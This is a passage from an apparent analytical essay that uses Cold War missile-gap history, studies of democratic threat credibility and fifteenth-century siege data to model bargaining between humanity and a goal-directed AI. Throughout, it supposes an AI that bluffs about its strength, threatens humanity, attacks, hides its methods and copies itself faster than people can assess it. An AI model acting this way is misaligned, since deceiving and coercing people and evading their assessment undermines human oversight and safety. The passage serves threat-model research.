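The United States responded to the supposed missile gap mainly by arming, and after Sputnik it started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, it was ahead in ICBMs. The bargaining models leave out this response, since in them a party that fears a strong opponent can only offer more or fight. A weak AI that posed as a strong one might likewise prompt people to build defences or restrict its computing power. The bluff may still have helped the Soviet Union, because the United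 States might have pressed harder if it had known the truth.

American overestimates of Soviet strength may have encouraged caution, just as overestimating the AI leads humanity to make the safe offer in the running example. But Soviet secrecy also led the United States to take risks to gather information. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed about two weeks later.

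Learning the truth could also be dangerous. In September 1961, the agencies concluded that Soviet ICBMs were a grave threat to some American cities but only a "limited threat" to nuclear forces based in the United States. This might have encouraged an American leader who wanted to strike first. The United States also now had a secret of its own, because Soviet leaders could not be sure how much the satellites had shown.

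A second crisis over Berlin was under way at the time. Khrushchev withdrew his new deadline on 17 October 1961, four days before a senior American official publicly described how far ahead the United States was, so that speech cannot explain his retreat. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. If so, the exposure of that shortage helped to cause the Cuban missile crisis, even though it had solved an earlier problem.

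The superpowers avoided war both before and after the photographs, so this case cannot show whether one-sided information made war more likely.

### Whether openness makes a state's threats more believable

A larger set of crises offers a better test. Democracies are usually more open than other states, and one long-standing argument is that their openness should weaken the threats they make. Voters suffer in wars and can remove leaders who start them, so an opponent might expect a democratic government to back down.

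*Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz, 1999) compared this with the opposite view, that public politics makes a threat more believable. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose the next election. Opposition parties have a reason to reveal that a government lacks support for a war, and if they support the government instead, they confirm that it is serious. A free press also lets foreigners judge a country's strength and willingness to fight.

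A simplified version of Schultz's model shows when this helps. A challenger can threaten a target to get a prize the target holds. If the target resists, the challenger must either fight or back down. Suppose the target gets 1 if it keeps the prize, 0 if it gives in, and −1 from a war. The target then gives in if more than half of the threats it faces are genuine. The challenger gets 1 if the target gives in, 0 if it makes no threat, and −1 if it backs down.

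Suppose that 30 challengers in 100 would fight, and the target cannot tell which. Those 30 make threats, and another 30 bluff. The target resists half of all threats, just enough to make bluffing worthless on average. If the target can see who would fight, bluffing is pointless and the target gives in to every genuine threat.

| Challengers in 100 that would fight | Can the target tell which? | Threats | Successful threats | Wars |
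|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| 30 | Yes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 60 | No | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 | Yes | 60 | 60 | 0 |

When few challengers would fight, openness prevents wars without reducing the number of successful threats. When most would fight, openness only stops the rest from bluffing successfully. As in the models where the AI makes the demand, transparency can bring either peace or worse terms, depending on what the other side would believe without it.

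Schultz tested the two views on 1,654 military disputes between 1816 and 1980. In each, one state had at least threatened force, and Schultz recorded whether the target responded with a military threat or action of its own. Targets should resist democratic threats more often if those threats are less believable, and less often if they are more believable.

Targets were less likely to resist when the initiator of a dispute was a democracy. In a typical dispute over policy between two minor powers, the estimated chance of a military response was 34% if the initiator was a democracy and 43% if it was not. Being a democracy reduced resistance about as much as being a major power did. These figures exclude disputes during the two world wars. When those were included, the effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

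Schultz also considered whether democracies simply choose targets likely to give in. Adjusting for how readily each target state responded to challenges in general reduced the estimated effect by about 30%. Schultz judged this reduction too small to support that explanation but could not rule it out. Schultz also acknowledged a weakness in the theory, since it is unclear why voters would punish a leader for a failed bluff if bluffing is sometimes a sensible strategy.

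If an AI threatened humanity, humanity's position would resemble that of the democratic targets in Schultz's data. Democratic targets were about as likely as others to respond with force, so there is no sign that open states give in more easily. The data do not show what terms these targets eventually accepted.

### The challenge to Schultz's result

In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) re-examined the data sets most often used to study this question and found that they contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. The data also did not properly measure whether threats worked, because a state that sends no troops in response to a threat may still refuse to comply.

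Schultz's figures partly support this criticism, since the initiator had made no demand for change in about 27% of cases. Dropping these cases did not alter the result, but the problem of how to measure success remains. Downes and Sechser used a newer data set of coercive threats and their outcomes, and found that threats by democracies succeeded no more often than threats by other states.

Even a good measure of success can mislead, because states choose which crises to enter. Downes and Glaser make this point about nuclear threats in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. If either side can withdraw as a crisis develops, the crises that continue are mostly between well-matched opponents, and nobody can predict their outcome beforehand. The same could be true of threats by democracies: if most opponents who believed a democracy gave in before it made a formal threat,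 the recorded threats would mainly involve opponents who doubted it. Democracies could then have an advantage that the success rate does not show.

The evidence that openness strengthens a state's threats is therefore disputed, but neither study suggests that openness weakens them, which is mildly reassuring for humanity. However, democracies also keep military secrets, so the studies do not show what would happen to a state that had none.

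### When nobody understands a new weapon

Both superpowers knew what a nuclear missile could do, even when one was unsure how many the other had. With AI, people are also unsure how well the weapon itself would work. Tchaouchev (2025) studied an earlier case of this kind, the arrival of effective cannons in fifteenth-century Europe. (The paper's main title, *Learning When to Fight*, is the same as that of the model by Gibilisco and colleagues.)

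Cannons had existed in Europe for over a century, but early ones were of little use against walls. Better gunpowder and longer barrels changed this by the 1440s. Some commanders noticed, while others still trusted their walls. An attacker and a defender could therefore both expect to do well in a siege, which made it harder to agree on a surrender.

In 1453, the Ottoman army captured Constantinople after a siege of 53 days. Its cannons were no more advanced than those in Western Europe, but it used them better, firing groups of guns at the same point and continuing to fire so that the defenders had no time for repairs. The guns broke through walls that no besieging army had breached in a thousand years. Eyewitnesses spread the news, and attackers elsewhere began to display their guns before a siege to persuade defenders to surrender.

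Tchaouchev collected records of 357 sieges between 1443 and 1463 and compared places easy to reach from Constantinople, which would have heard the details sooner, with places harder to reach. In the five years after the city fell, an area one standard deviation closer, measured by transport costs, had an estimated 94% fewer sieges, or about one fewer in total. The effect weakened later, as expected once the news had reached everyone.

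The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The margin of error runs from about a third fewer sieges to almost none, and a simpler version of the analysis implies a fall of about half. Sieges in nearer and more distant places may also have followed different trends before 1453. Tchaouchev found no similar decline near Normandy or Gascony, where the French had also used cannons effectively. Tchaouchev attributes this to the lesser fame of the walls there, but a sceptic could treat the lack of a similar decline as evidence against the theory.

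The number of wars did not fall either. Tchaouchev suggests that defenders who no longer trusted their walls had more reason to meet the enemy in the open, where cannons were less useful. Better information may therefore have changed where armies fought more than whether they fought.

This uncertainty was not clearly one-sided. Attackers and defenders both had to guess how well cannons would work, and both learned more from the siege. Defenders had some private information, such as how much food they had stored, but this mattered less if cannons could break the walls in a day. The case is closer to Goldstein's account, in which the two sides disagree about who would win, than to the running example. Gibilisco and colleagues suggest that the case may support their finding that more uncertainty about relative strength leads to more war. But their model is about learning in secret, and the fall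 of Constantinople was public.

An AI attack could reveal as much about the power of AI as the siege of Constantinople did about the power of cannons. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small example. A larger demonstration would help both sides agree on their odds of winning a war, but it might be very destructive, and an AI could still keep its best methods secret.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

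The United States and the Soviet Union had dealt with each other for decades and had fought as allies in the Second World War. Americans misjudged how many missiles Khrushchev had, but they knew roughly what a Soviet leader might want and fear. People have no such experience with an AI that has its own goals, although the AI could read about people.

The United States could also correct its mistake by counting launch sites, which are large and stay in one place. Satellites could photograph an AI's data centres, but the photographs wouldn't show what its software can do. Developers can examine the software, but only while they control the AI or have a copy of it.

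Penkovskiy could reveal Khrushchev's bluff because he was one person in a large government and did not share its aims. If an AI's forces were mostly copies of a single model, they might include no one like him. A different AI system that worked alongside them might be a better source.

The United States also had time. It reached a reasonably accurate count four years after the first Soviet test, and that count remained useful because the Soviet Union needed about eighteen months or more to prepare a new launch site. An AI that could improve or copy itself within weeks might make such a count out of date before anyone finished it.
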